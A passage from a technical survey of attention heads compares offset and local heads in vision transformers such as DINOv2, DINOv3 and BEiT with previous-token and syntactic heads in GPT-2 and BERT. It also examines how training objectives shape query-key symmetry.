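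The construction also fits text, where the previous-token head belongs to a larger family of heads with a fixed offset. A previous-token head is one cell of a one-dimensional filter, and the "look-back-two" head in the two-layer language model is another. With position vectors alone, that head puts about 0.59 of its attention two tokens back and 0.28 on the previous token. BERT has no causal mask, so its heads can also attend to later tokens. *exBERT* (2019) shows a BERT head that attended to the following word in all 50 cases examined.

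### Position in DINOv2 and DINOv3

Most of the models that Walmer and colleagues studied add a position vector to each patch before the first layer. DINOv2, a later ViT that learns without labels, does the same, but its successor DINOv3 uses rotary encoding. *INSID3* (2026) compares one point in an image with every patch of another image and finds that DINOv3's features match strongly at the same absolute location, whatever is there. This effect is much weaker in DINOv2.

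Some heads use position without a fixed offset. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) describes late heads in both models whose queries target a location that depends on the object, whereas an offset head uses the same displacement for every patch. In an image of two cows, the queries from both cows target the image border in DINOv2's layers 2 to 4, and from layer 6 onward they target different locations for each cow.

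*Growing to See* (2026) examines DINOv3 models trained by starting with a shallow network and adding layers. In these models, attention around layers 3 to 6 is short-range, concentrated and dependent on the current patch, then broadens across much of the rest of the network. In the ordinary DINOv3 baseline, the more local phase continues into the middle layers. So local attention persists in current models, though these measures, like average distance, do not measure the direction of attention.

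*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of direction in rotary models. Each head of a rotary ViT-Base has 32 pairs of query and key dimensions, half of which rotate with the patch's row and half with its column. With the row rotations removed in every layer, a linear classifier could no longer predict a patch's row from its vector, but could still predict its column.

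Rotary encoding supplies only the displacement between two patches, but these models also represent absolute position. Mannes and colleagues traced this absolute position information to the edge of the image. At the input to block 4, classifiers predicted row and column correctly for 95 to 100 per cent of border patches but only 14 to 56 per cent of interior ones.

They then withheld all rotations from the first six blocks and restored them in the last six. The later blocks rebuilt 50 to 71 per cent of the lost spatial structure, measured by how much more alike the vectors of nearby patches are than those of distant ones. Some heads restored mainly one axis. Head 2 of DINOv3, for example, accounted for 9.3 points of accuracy in reading columns and 0.9 in reading rows. These may not be offset heads, though, because "head 2" here means the second head index in all six later blocks at once,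 and Mannes and colleagues acknowledge that the attention statistics they examined don't explain what such heads compute.

### Do the pattern and the computation match?

Offset heads match previous-token heads in their attention pattern, since both put most of their attention at one fixed displacement, whatever the content. Soft and axial heads don't match because they lack a single direction, and strict heads don't match because they don't attend to any neighbour.

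However, a previous-token head corresponds to only one offset head, because a grid has several directions and causal text has only one. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a separate head for each direction (right, below, left and above) in layer 1 of a ViT with ViT-Base's shape, and four similar heads in layer 2.

In the layer-2 heads that Li and colleagues examined, patches at the edge of the image with no neighbour in the required direction attended to the CLS token. Language-model heads similarly tend to attend to the first token when there is no match.

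The computation is harder to compare, because L2H2's method in GPT-2 can't work in a standard ViT. Without a causal mask, a score that rises with position would send attention to the far end of the grid. An offset head in a ViT with absolute positions has to match one patch's position vector to another's, as the first-layer head in the two-layer text model does. *LookHere* (2024) is closer to GPT-2 because it masks eight of the twelve heads in each layer so that each can attend in only one direction, an idea taken from the causal mask.

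Rotary models offer a better basis for comparison, since the same mechanism is available in text and images. Suppose part of a head's query and part of its key are the same for every token. After rotation, that part of the attention score depends only on the displacement Δ between the two tokens:

score(Δ) = Σ a_m cos(θ_m Δ + φ_m)

Here θ_m is the rotation speed of pair m, and the learned weights set the strength a_m and the phase φ_m. If the phases make all the cosines peak at Δ = −1, the head is a previous-token head. In a rotary ViT, row pairs can peak at a row offset of zero and column pairs at a column offset of −1, which gives a left-neighbour head.

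Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) report in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that the language model Gemma builds its positional attention patterns from the highest frequencies, the pairs that rotate fastest and so best separate adjacent tokens. Finding that DINOv3's local heads also use the highest frequencies this way would be good evidence of a shared QK circuit. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers* formally defines positional and content-based behaviour in a head and provides a metric for each, which might serve as a common test.

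### What later layers do with the information

In language models, previous-token heads have at least one known use, which is to supply the keys of induction heads. The experiment on L4H11 shows the effect on a prediction. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) provides further causal evidence from a larger model. It prompts Gemma-2 9B with sums whose answers are all one too high, and the model infers the rule and applies it to a new sum. Ablating the model's previous-token heads almost completely restores ordinary addition.

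No one has established a comparable use for offset heads. Walmer and colleagues suggest that they let a ViT check whether two features occur side by side in a particular arrangement, and the experts Li and colleagues consulted compared a right-neighbour head to one cell of a 3 by 3 filter. Both ideas are plausible, and either would make offset heads more like the previous-token heads that join the pieces of a split word than like those used for induction. An image model could also pair an offset head with a later matching head, but this is still a hypothesis.

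Li and colleagues propose another use, based on a head in which each patch attends to the one below it and the bottom row attends to CLS. They think this pattern explains how information passes row by row to CLS for classification. But a token receives information from the tokens it attends to. This head therefore moves information up the image and from CLS to the bottom row, so the pattern can't deliver any to CLS.

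### Are offset heads "absolutely necessary"?

Walmer and colleagues believe that offset heads are "absolutely necessary" because a ViT has no other easy, built-in way to test how two features are arranged. Their evidence is that all 20 models have them. This shows that the heads form reliably under many training methods, but neither the paper nor its appendix includes an ablation of them. The heads could be useful, or merely easy to learn, without being necessary.

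A ViT with absolute positions has another possible way to convey direction. The model adds a position vector to each patch, so a head's OV circuit can carry position along with content. A soft head could then write both "A" and A's column into B's vector, and a later MLP could compare that column with B's own. Averaging over several neighbours might blur the signal, but this possibility weakens the argument that symmetrical attention can't convey direction. The method is less available to a rotary model, which rotates queries and keys but not values.

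Li and colleagues come nearest to an ablation. Using 1,000 ImageNet images, they removed each head of a ViT in turn by setting its attention matrix to zero. Removing a layer-1 head that always attends to the patch above changed that layer's output considerably but barely changed the final predictions. They think a layer-2 head that also attends to the patch above masks the effect of removing it. But a strict local head in layer 1 was among the most important in the model. Removing it took the correct answer out of the top five predictions for one image of a macaw.

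At least in that model, no single head that attends upward is necessary for classification, but such heads might still be necessary as a group. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some heads may matter only once others are removed. A fair test would remove all the offset heads together, compare the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number of other heads from the same layers, and include a task that depends on spatial arrangement, such as telling left from right.

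Training a ViT without position vectors gives an indirect test, because the patches then carry no signal from which to build a reliable fixed offset. *SAF3R* (2026) found no positional heads in MapAnything, a 3D-reconstruction transformer that adds no positional encoding before attention. *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* (2026) reports that, without position vectors, a ViT-Base's ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.99 to 79.39 per cent, and its score on ADE, which tests segmentation (labelling regions of an image), fell from 28.40 to 24.59. If such a model has no offset heads, they are not necessary for reasonably good classification, though their absence may explain part of the drop in segmentation. The models may still infer some positions from content, since sky, for example, tends to be at the top.

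A network trained with position information depends on it far more. When Mannes and colleagues moved the position features of three such ViTs between patches of the same image, accuracy fell by 24 to 31 points more than when they moved them to the same patch of a different image. Moving features within an image gives the network false positions, which may do more harm than having none, and it disrupts every use of position at once. It is unknown how much of the accuracy loss comes from disrupting offset heads.

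## How do the head types found in BERT compare with those found in vision transformers?

BERT is a closer match for a vision transformer (ViT) than GPT-2 is because, like a ViT, it has no causal mask and its input begins with a CLS token. Any difference between BERT and ViT heads must therefore come from something else, possibly the rest of the input. BERT's input is a sequence of words, with separator tokens that mark where one text ends and the next begins, while a ViT's is a grid of image patches.

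### Sorting heads in text encoders

Most names for attention heads in text encoders (models that turn an input into vectors instead of continuing it) come from three 2019 studies, each of which sorted heads differently.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, measured where each of BERT-base's 144 heads sends its attention. They used 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens, each containing two paragraphs with a separator token (SEP) after each paragraph. Four heads gave more than half their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the two SEP tokens, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly.

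To find syntactic heads, they treated the word that each head attended to most as its prediction of a grammatical partner, and checked the predictions against annotated newspaper sentences. Partners often sit at a typical distance, so they compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at the best fixed offset. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 per cent accuracy, against 40.0 for the rule. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3 per cent accuracy, against 51.7. For noun compounds, the best head scored 70.4 and the rule 70.2, so that head may not be detecting compounds at all. No head did well across all relations, though one was fairly good at coreference. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found heads that specialise in particular relations but none that did well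 across all of them, both in BERT and in RoBERTa, a retrained version of it.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted attention maps by their appearance. A map has a row for each attending token and a column for each attended one. They named five patterns:

- vertical, where most tokens attend to the same few, usually CLS and SEP
- diagonal, where tokens attend to the previous or following token
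- vertical plus diagonal, a mixture of the two
- block, where tokens attend within their own sentence in a two-sentence input
- heterogeneous, which covers everything else

They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained an image classifier on them, then ran it on up to 1,000 examples from each of several language tasks. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86. The share of maps classified as heterogeneous ranged from 32 per cent on MRPC to 61 per cent on QQP. Both tasks involve judging whether two pieces of text mean the same, so similar tasks can give very different shares. The BERT model also differed, because they fine-tuned a copy for each task.

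In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used explicit rules to classify heads in the encoder of a translation model, which has 6 layers of 8 heads. They called a head positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90 per cent of the time, and syntactic if it finds a word's grammatical partner at least 10 per cent more often than choosing the word at the best fixed offset would. They also found a first-layer head that points to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head pointed to the rarest token in 66 per cent of sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon token.

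They then pruned the encoder by giving each head a gate and adding a penalty for each open gate. With 4 of 48 encoder heads left, the subtitle model lost 0.25 points of BLEU, which scores the overlap with reference translations. A model trained on a harder dataset kept 10 heads and lost 0.15 points. The subtitle model still had heads for every named function when 17 remained. With fewer, some positional heads began to track syntax as well, so a head's type can change when other heads are removed.

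### Sorting heads in a ViT

Li and colleagues looked for clusters of similar attention maps because they had no grammar to check the heads against. They first separated the attention between patches from the attention to and from CLS. For the attention between patches, they kept the strongest 1 per cent of weights, compressed each map with a small neural network, and plotted the results so that similar maps lay close together. They summarized the clusters as 13 patterns built from four shapes: diagonal, horizontal, vertical and block. The diagonal and horizontal patterns appeared in lower layers and mostly stayed the same across images, while the vertical and block patterns appeared in higher layers and depended on the image.

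Separating out CLS also helped explain why particular heads matter. Li and colleagues measured a head's importance by removing it and recording the change in four quantities: the probability of the correct class, the full set of class probabilities, the layer's output for CLS, and its output for the patches. They could also block only part of a head's attention. For the macaw image, the strict local head in the first layer mattered because of its attention between patches, and another first-layer head mattered because CLS attended to itself. A last-layer head mattered because of the attention between CLS and the patches, with CLS attending to the bird's blue wings.

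The CLS token has a similar role in both models, but its attention looks different. Clark and colleagues report that CLS attention in BERT's last layer has an average entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to even attention over about 49 tokens. In the ViT's last layer, individual heads can focus CLS attention on particular image regions. This contrast may be smaller than it seems, because the BERT figure is an average over heads, while Li and colleagues chose the ViT heads for their importance.

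Yeh and colleagues studied both kinds of model by mapping queries and keys together. Distance on such a map only approximates attention, but it does so fairly well before the vectors are reduced to two or three dimensions, where the correlation between query-key distance and dot product was −0.94 in BERT and −0.87 to −0.88 in two ViTs. On the maps, BERT heads that attend to the next token appeared as spirals or small clumps. In a ViT with 32-pixel patches, four heads in layers 1 and 2 attended to the left, right, upper and lower neighbours, and heads in layers 3 and 4 attended along whole rows or columns.

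### Pairing the patterns

The table pairs the five classes of Kovaleva and colleagues with the nearest patterns in ViTs.

| Pattern in BERT | Nearest pattern in a ViT | What the likeness hides |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal: previous or next token | Local: the patch itself or a neighbour | Text has two directions and a grid has at least four; the BERT class also takes in some syntactic heads |
| Vertical: CLS and separators | Many patches attend to one token or a few patches | BERT's targets are fixed special tokens; the ViT's are often parts of the object |
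| Vertical plus diagonal | Neighbour heads whose edge patches attend to CLS | In the ViT, the edge of the grid decides which patches attend to CLS; in BERT, the words often do |
| Block: own sentence | Region: patches of one object attend to each other | Separators mark the sentence for BERT; a ViT has to find the region from the image |
| Heterogeneous: everything else | Content-driven: hue, brightness, angle, object parts | The BERT class is a remainder and has no rule of its own |

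Papers differ in what they call a "diagonal" attention pattern. *The geometry of BERT* (2025) uses the term only for tokens that attend to themselves, and calls the lines on either side sub-diagonal and super-diagonal. Li and colleagues use it for attention to neighbours as well. Clark and colleagues found that most BERT heads pay little attention to the current token, so attention to neighbouring tokens matters more in BERT. In Li and colleagues' 14 by 14 grid of patches, a head that attends to the patch above produces a line 14 cells from the diagonal of the attention map, which a classifier trained on BERT's maps might well miss.

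Heads in which tokens or patches attend to themselves can use different computations. Yeh and colleagues describe BERT heads that match by identity, with each token attending to itself and to other copies of the same word. In the ViT head that they examined, each patch attended only to itself. The head's query and key weights were nearly the same (a correlation of 0.94), so its QK circuit is close to symmetric. This head could be matching by content or by position, since two patches of a photograph are rarely identical. Testing it on an image tiled with copies of one patch would help distinguish these explanations, because the head should spread its attention over the copies only if it matches by content.

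A vertical stripe in an attention map means that many tokens attend to the same token. Kovaleva and colleagues expected some of BERT's stripes to fall on meaningful words, such as nouns or negations, but found them almost entirely on CLS and SEP. In ViTs, Li and colleagues found vertical stripes on image patches, often ones that matter for the class, such as a cat's face. Images have no separator, and the maps with these stripes exclude CLS. The two findings are therefore nearly opposite, even though both patterns are called vertical. BERT's vertical heads are more like the ViT heads in which patches attend to CLS, which Li and colleagues also found in the CLS part of the matrix. Clark and colleagues think BERT's heads attend to SEP when their usual function doesn't apply, which makes SEP a candidate attention sink.

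**Block and region.** BERT's input marks the boundary between two sentences with SEP and a learned vector that indicates which text each token belongs to, but a ViT's input has no such mark around an object such as a cat. The attention maps also differ in shape. A sentence shows up as one solid block. A ViT's sequence follows the grid row by row, so if an object covers 5 columns and 4 rows of patches, and all its patches attend to one another, the map shows 16 separate small squares.

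In vision transformers, Li and colleagues call a pattern content-relevant if it changes from image to image, whereas a BERT map counts as heterogeneous if it fits none of the other four classes. Kovaleva and colleagues therefore treat the share of heterogeneous maps only as an upper limit on the share of heads that might capture linguistic structure. Some syntactic heads may also fall outside this class. When Kovaleva and colleagues searched for heads that link verbs with subjects or nouns with pronouns, the candidates had diagonal maps, because related words in English are often next to each other.

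Voita and colleagues' rare-word head has no obvious counterpart in the table. Word frequency comes from counting tokens in a vocabulary, and a ViT has no vocabulary of patches.

### Partners with and without labels

Linguists have annotated which verb each object belongs to, so researchers can check whether a syntactic head attends to the right word. Few images have comparable labels. Yeh and colleagues labelled patches with a segmentation model, but its labels show only what a patch belongs to, such as a dog, and not which other patch it should attend to. They therefore made their own images, in which they knew which patches were alike. Colour gradients revealed the hue and brightness heads, and striped patterns revealed a head that separates patches by the spacing and angle of the stripes.

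These heads match patches that resemble each other, whereas a verb and its object are different kinds of word linked by a grammatical relation. A closer counterpart to a syntactic head would attend from a rider to the horse rather than to other riders. Some image datasets label such relations, usually between boxes around whole objects. A box covers many patches, so a test would have to count attention to any patch in the horse's box. It would also have to compare the result with that of attending at a fixed displacement. Horses are usually below their riders, so a head that always attends downward could score well without tracking the relation.

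### How far the labels depend on thresholds and inputs

A head can count as positional under one study's rule but not under another's. Suppose a head gives all its attention to the previous token for 60 per cent of tokens and to SEP for the rest. Its attention to the previous token averages 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5 that Clark and colleagues used, but the head fails the 90 per cent rule of Voita and colleagues. Their rule for syntactic heads also depends on whether "10 per cent" means a relative improvement or percentage points. In one of their models, the best head for linking adverbs to verbs was right 52 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for the fixed offset, which is a relative improvement of 13 per cent but a gain of only 6 percentage points.

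Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, proposed a single score for every role. For each token, they list the tokens that a head with that role should attend to, and divide the average attention per listed token by the average over all tokens. Attention spread evenly over all tokens scores 1 for any role and input length, which would remove the difference in chance levels between a text model and a ViT. The maximum score still rises with input length, so a head that gives half its attention to one neighbour scores 64 on a 128-token text and 98.5 on a ViT's 197 tokens. They label a head only if a statistical test shows that its average score over many sentences exceeds a threshold. One head's average exceeded a threshold of 3, but its scores varied so much between sentences that it failed the test.

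Results also depend on the text used. Voita and colleagues' best head for linking verbs to subjects reached 77 per cent accuracy in the model trained on subtitles. In the model trained on the other dataset, the best head reached 45 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the fixed offset. They suspect that the subject matters more for translating subtitles because subtitles mix "I", "you" and "she". Yeh and colleagues saw a layered pattern in some of BERT's later heads only with sentence pairs from a test of logical entailment.

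The evidence from images is more limited. Yeh and colleagues displayed 200 sentences for each text dataset, but only ten images for one ViT and four for the other. Li and colleagues used 1,000 images from the ten classes that the model predicted best and the ten it predicted worst, which leaves out the classes in between. They report mostly similar findings on a second dataset and on three other ViTs. But their 1 per cent cutoff keeps about 384 of the 38,416 weights between patches, or about two per patch, however weak they are, so a head with almost even attention still produces a pattern.

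Some patterns also change when researchers measure attention differently. Each head's value vectors have 64 dimensions in BERT-base, so with more than 64 tokens, different attention weights can produce the same output. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) removes the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output and repeats the five-way classification. Vertical patterns become less common, block and diagonal ones become more common, and the heterogeneous share barely changes. ViT-Base has the same ambiguity, because it has 197 tokens and heads of the same size.

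*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) traces how much each input word contributes to a token's vector. Vertical and diagonal patterns largely fade in this analysis, because each head's input vectors already mix information from many words. Block patterns remain visible up to layer 4. Of the five BERT classes, block therefore seems to best describe where information from the input goes, at least in the early layers.

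### Do the labelled heads matter to the model?

Voita and colleagues found that pruning a translation model removed the heads with positional and syntactic roles last. In BERT, the evidence for linguistic heads is weaker. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) reports almost no correlation (0.015) between whether a head survives pruning and whether its attention pattern is heterogeneous. Many of the surviving heads had diagonal patterns, which fits the translation result for positional heads. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads that link words with related roles in an event, such as a person and their emotion, but disabling either one did not lower accuracy on any task they tested.

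Some heads even make predictions worse. When Kovaleva and colleagues replaced one head's attention with uniform attention, accuracy on some tasks rose by up to 1.2 per cent. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with a photograph of an overskirt. A last-layer head made CLS attend to a fence in the background, and removing that head raised the probability of the correct class. The interventions differ because uniform attention still passes on an average of the value vectors, while Li and colleagues removed the head's contribution entirely by setting its attention to zero.

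The most direct test of syntactic labels was on a causal model, GPT-2 small. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) took four heads that an earlier study had identified with Voita and colleagues' 10 per cent rule. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend from the verb only to "bed", and checked whether the model then preferred "made" to "blooming". On a scale where 1 means the model treats "flower" as the subject and 0 means it treats "bed" as the subject, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72. The heads therefore have some influence, but most of the preference for the correct subject remained. The effect on this measure was not significantly different from that of changing random heads, though it was on a second measure, which used the whole next-word distribution. The result may not carry over to encoders such as BERT,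 but it weakens the case for inferring a head's syntactic function from its attention pattern.

*Beyond Sequence Order* (2026) offers partial evidence on newer encoders. It adds syntactic information to the position signal of several models, including ModernBERT, a recent encoder that uses rotary encoding. In 17 of 20 cases where the altered ModernBERT chose the grammatical sentence and the original did not, the altered model also put more attention on the verb's object. So attention between verbs and objects is still associated with grammatical success in at least one modern encoder. However, the measurement averages over all heads, so it doesn't show whether ModernBERT has a dedicated object head like BERT's.

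## How does the training objective shape which heads appear?

GPT-2 and a vision transformer (ViT) differ in modality, attention mask and training objective, so if GPT-2 has a kind of head that the ViT lacks, any of the three could be the reason. Replacing GPT-2 with BERT removes the difference in masks, but the objectives usually still differ, because BERT was trained to fill in hidden words and most ViTs were trained on other tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph.

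### Separating modality from objective

Models can be sorted into four groups by modality and by whether their training is autoregressive or bidirectional. An autoregressive model predicts each token from the tokens before it, while a bidirectional model can use the tokens on both sides.

| | Autoregressive | Bidirectional |
|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-2, Pythia, LLaMA: the source of most head names, including induction heads | BERT, RoBERTa: sorted by Clark and colleagues, Kovaleva and colleagues and others |
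| Images | ImageGPT: outside the main surveys of ViT heads | BEiT, MAE, DINO, supervised ViTs: surveyed by Walmer and colleagues and others |

Models in the same row of the table share a modality, and models in the same column share the direction of their attention. A difference between the heads of two models in the same row therefore can't come from modality. GPT-2 and a ViT differ in both modality and attention direction, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two.

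ImageGPT would complete the comparison because it applies GPT's autoregressive method to images, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Efficient Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning*. Their paper also shows why few people use it. A linear classifier trained on features from the largest ImageGPT, which has 6.8 billion parameters, reaches 72.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, while the same test on a DINO model with 85 million parameters gives 78.2 per cent. But researchers could use ImageGPT to answer questions that they can't answer with a standard ViT. For example, GPT-2's head L2H2 relies on the causal mask to find the previous token, and a similar head in ImageGPT would show that this method depends on the mask and not on text.

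The cell for bidirectional image models also groups models that share unrestricted attention but learned to do different things. BEiT and MAE learn to fill in hidden patches, much as BERT learns to fill in hidden words. A supervised ViT never predicts a patch, because its loss depends only on the class it assigns to the whole image.

Architecture can matter even when modality and objective stay the same. Li, Yang and colleagues tested whether networks trained with DINO's objective could match regions between two altered copies of an image. An ordinary ViT matched 95 per cent of regions correctly, while a multi-stage transformer, which merges neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper, matched 66 per cent.

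### How training changes W_QK

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, offer a mathematical reason for the objective to leave a mark on attention. Their argument concerns W_QK, the matrix that sets where a head attends. If x_i and x_j are the vectors of two tokens, written as columns, token i's score for token j before the softmax is

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

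To change this score, training has to add some multiple of x_i x_jᵀ to W_QK. This is a matrix whose entry in row m and column k is the m-th number in x_i times the k-th number in x_j. It has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Adding up the contributions of all pairs gives

ΔW_QK ∝ Σ_i Σ_j β_ij x_i x_jᵀ

where j runs over the tokens that the model may use to predict token i, and β_ij measures how much token j contributed to the error in that prediction. The derivation leaves out the softmax. Real training also updates W_Q and W_K separately, but Saponati and colleagues show that for small steps this changes W_QK by a sum of rank-one terms as well.

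Suppose x_i = (1, 2) and x_j = (3, 1). When token j helps predict token i, training adds a multiple of [[3, 1], [6, 2]] to W_QK. When token i helps predict token j, it adds a multiple of the transpose, [[3, 6], [1, 2]]. If the two multiples are equal, the sum is proportional to [[6, 7], [7, 4]], which is symmetric. Bidirectional training produces both terms, so it pushes W_QK towards symmetry. Autoregressive training produces only one, because the later token never helps predict the earlier one.

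Saponati and colleagues assume that β_ij and β_ji are roughly equal, as the argument requires. Masked training complicates the argument further, because it hides only 15 to 30 per cent of the tokens at a time in BERT-style models. Saponati and colleagues count the pairs in which both tokens are hidden and estimate that about a quarter of the updates are symmetric. But one hidden token can provide little information about another, so symmetry seems more likely to build up over many examples, as each word in a pair is sometimes hidden while the other is visible.

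For autoregressive training, they predict that a few columns of W_QK will become unusually large. Column k multiplies the k-th number in the attended token's vector, while row m multiplies the m-th number in the attending token's vector. A very large column therefore makes attention depend heavily on one dimension of the attended token. They expect this because words that tend to come early in a text serve as context for many later words, while few words help to predict them.

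The proof of this second claim is weaker. The squared lengths of a matrix's columns add up to the same total as those of its rows, so columns can't be larger overall, and only the number of outliers can differ. The last step of the proof states that row lengths vary more than column lengths, but the conclusion requires the opposite. The evidence for large columns therefore comes mainly from measurements of real models.

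### Scoring symmetry and directionality

The symmetry score splits a matrix M into a symmetric part, M_s = (M + Mᵀ)/2, and a skew-symmetric part, M_n = (M − Mᵀ)/2. With ‖M‖² for the sum of the squared entries, the score is

s = 2 (‖M_s‖² − ‖M_n‖²) / ‖M‖²

For M = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], the symmetric part is [[1, 1], [1, 1]], with squared size 4. The skew-symmetric part is [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], with squared size 2. M itself has squared size 6, so s = 2 × (4 − 2)/6 = 2/3.

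This formula gives a fully symmetric matrix a score of 2, although Saponati and colleagues state that the maximum is 1. Without the leading 2, the range is −1 to 1, as they intend, and the example scores 1/3. Their published scores fit either version, since the highest is 0.77. Both versions rank the models in the same order, but the interpretation of a score depends on which one they used. For BERT-base, a score of 0.51 means that the symmetric part makes up about 76 per cent of the matrix's squared size if the maximum is 1, and about 63 per cent if it is 2. In a large random matrix, the symmetric part makes up close to 50 per cent.

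The directionality score compares unusually long rows with unusually long columns:

d = (r − c) / (r + c)

Here r is the total length of the rows whose length exceeds the average by a chosen number of standard deviations, and c is the same total for columns. A score of −1 means all the outliers are columns, so autoregressive models should have negative scores.

The scores below, from the appendix, are medians over each model's layers. Where the appendix lists several versions of BEiT-base, the table gives the range.

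| Model | Input | Training | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | text | masked | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | text | masked | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ModernBERT-base | text | masked | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| BEiT-base | images | masked | 0.39 to 0.40 | −0.14 to −0.10 |
| GPT-2 | text | autoregressive | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA2-13B | text | autoregressive | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | text | autoregressive | 0.00 | −0.58 |

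On both symmetry and directionality, BEiT scores closer to BERT than GPT-2 does, as expected if the training method mattered more than the modality. But ModernBERT, a newer masked model, is about as asymmetric as GPT-2. Directionality separates masked from autoregressive models less cleanly. BERT-tiny, a two-layer masked model, scores −0.79, which is further than GPT-2 in the direction expected of autoregressive models. The appendix also lists LLaMA3-8B twice, at −0.65 and 0.01, with no explanation of the difference. Saponati and colleagues report the same overall split among vision and audio models, but they show those results in plots and tabulate only BEiT's.

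Differences between published models could also come from their size, data or architecture. Saponati and colleagues therefore trained the same 12-layer architecture on the same text to predict either masked tokens or the next token. The scores for symmetry and column dominance both start near zero in an untrained network. With training, the masked version became more symmetric, especially in its later layers, and the next-token version developed stronger column dominance. These differences appeared on all three text datasets.

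This experiment rules out modality as the cause, but it changes the mask and the objective together. Models such as T5, which pair a bidirectional encoder with a causal decoder, help separate the two. A single loss on the decoder's predictions trains both halves. The encoder was still more symmetric than the decoder, so bidirectional attention may produce symmetry even in a network that doesn't predict its own hidden tokens. The two halves did not differ significantly in directionality.

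### Can a symmetric head look only to the left?

Walmer and colleagues found that BEiT has offset heads, which attend to a neighbour on one side, and BERT has heads that attend to the previous or next token. Yet a symmetric W_QK appears to rule out such heads. Symmetry means that x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = x_jᵀ W_QK x_i, so a patch gives its left neighbour the same score that the neighbour gives it. If the head's scores also depend only on displacement, each patch must score its left and right neighbours equally, so the head can't prefer either side.

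A head whose scores are the same in both directions can still attend mostly to one side, because the softmax compares scores only within one patch's row of the attention matrix. For example, in a line of four patches, the scores between neighbours might be 9 for the first pair, 6 for the second and 3 for the third. The second patch then has a score of 9 with its left neighbour and 6 with its right, and the third patch has scores of 6 and 3. Both put about 20 times as much attention on the left neighbour as on the right. To maintain this ratio across 14 columns, the scores would have to fall by 36 from one edge of the image to the other. That is possible but awkward, and no one has reported a trained head that works this way.

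A simpler answer is that offset heads are only partly symmetric. Suppose that the position vector for column c is (cos θc, sin θc). A head that looks one column to the left can use a rotation by θ as its W_QK, which gives

score(i, j) = cos(θ(i − j − 1))

Attention from position i is highest at j = i − 1, the left neighbour. Without the leading factor of 2, the symmetry score of a rotation by θ is cos 2θ. If the wave completes one cycle over 14 columns, θ is about 25.7 degrees and the symmetry score is 0.62. So a head can consistently prefer the left and still have a higher symmetry score than BERT-base's median.

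Adding heads together can hide even this asymmetry. Saponati and colleagues compute the symmetry score from a whole layer's W_QK, which is the sum of its heads' matrices. A head that looks one column to the right can use a rotation by −θ. Adding this to a rotation by θ gives 2 cos θ times the identity matrix, which is symmetric. A layer could therefore get the highest possible symmetry score even though each of its heads looks in only one direction.

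This kind of cancellation is plausible in real models. Li, Wang and colleagues found heads for all four directions in the first layer of a ViT, and BERT has similar numbers of previous-token and next-token heads. GPT-2 can't have next-token heads, so its previous-token heads have no opposites to cancel them. This could explain part of the gap between BERT and GPT-2, even if their individual heads were equally symmetric. Taking the median over layers also hides detail, since most offset heads in ViTs are in the early layers.

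Some position information never enters W_QK. LeViT adds its position biases directly to the attention scores, and rotary encoding acts on the queries and keys only after W_Q and W_K have produced them. In such models, a head can attend in one direction even if its W_QK is symmetric. Rotary encoding might also help explain ModernBERT's low score, though no one has tested this.

The published scores are therefore consistent with offset heads, but they don't show how those heads work. Scoring each of BEiT's heads separately and comparing the offset heads with the others would make this clearer.

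Another experiment suggests that bidirectional models benefit from starting out symmetric but need some asymmetry. Saponati and colleagues started masked text models with W_Q and W_K equal, which makes W_QK fully symmetric. The models lost some of this symmetry during training, though they stayed more symmetric than models with ordinary starting weights. The symmetric start led to a lower final loss in five of six comparisons. For a 12-layer model trained on the web dataset Red Pajama, the final loss was 0.274, compared with 0.297 for the ordinary version, and the model matched the ordinary version's final loss in 35 per cent fewer epochs.

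### Local and global heads in six vision transformers

Walmer and colleagues compared six ViTs that have the same modality and bidirectional attention but different training objectives. To measure how far each head attends, they averaged the distances between patches, weighted by attention, after scaling the patch grid to a square with sides of length 1.

All six models mixed local and global heads in most layers. The first layers had many global heads, contrary to what earlier work on supervised ViTs had suggested, and the average attention distance then fell around layers 3 to 6. In later layers of CLIP, DINO, MoCo and the supervised model, the distance rose again, and the last layers contained only global heads. In the two reconstruction models, MAE and BEiT, the distance stayed lower, and the last layers still had both local and global heads.

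This is probably because a model needs local detail in later layers to reconstruct every part of an image than to summarize the whole image. BEiT alone would be weak evidence for this, because its last layers also act as its decoder, the part that produces the reconstruction. But MAE has a separate decoder, which researchers discard after training, and its remaining layers still have local heads through the last layer.

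The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the training data also differed. But the supervised model and CLIP developed the same global attention in their late layers as DINO and MoCo, which were trained without labels or captions, so a difference in data alone is unlikely to explain the split.

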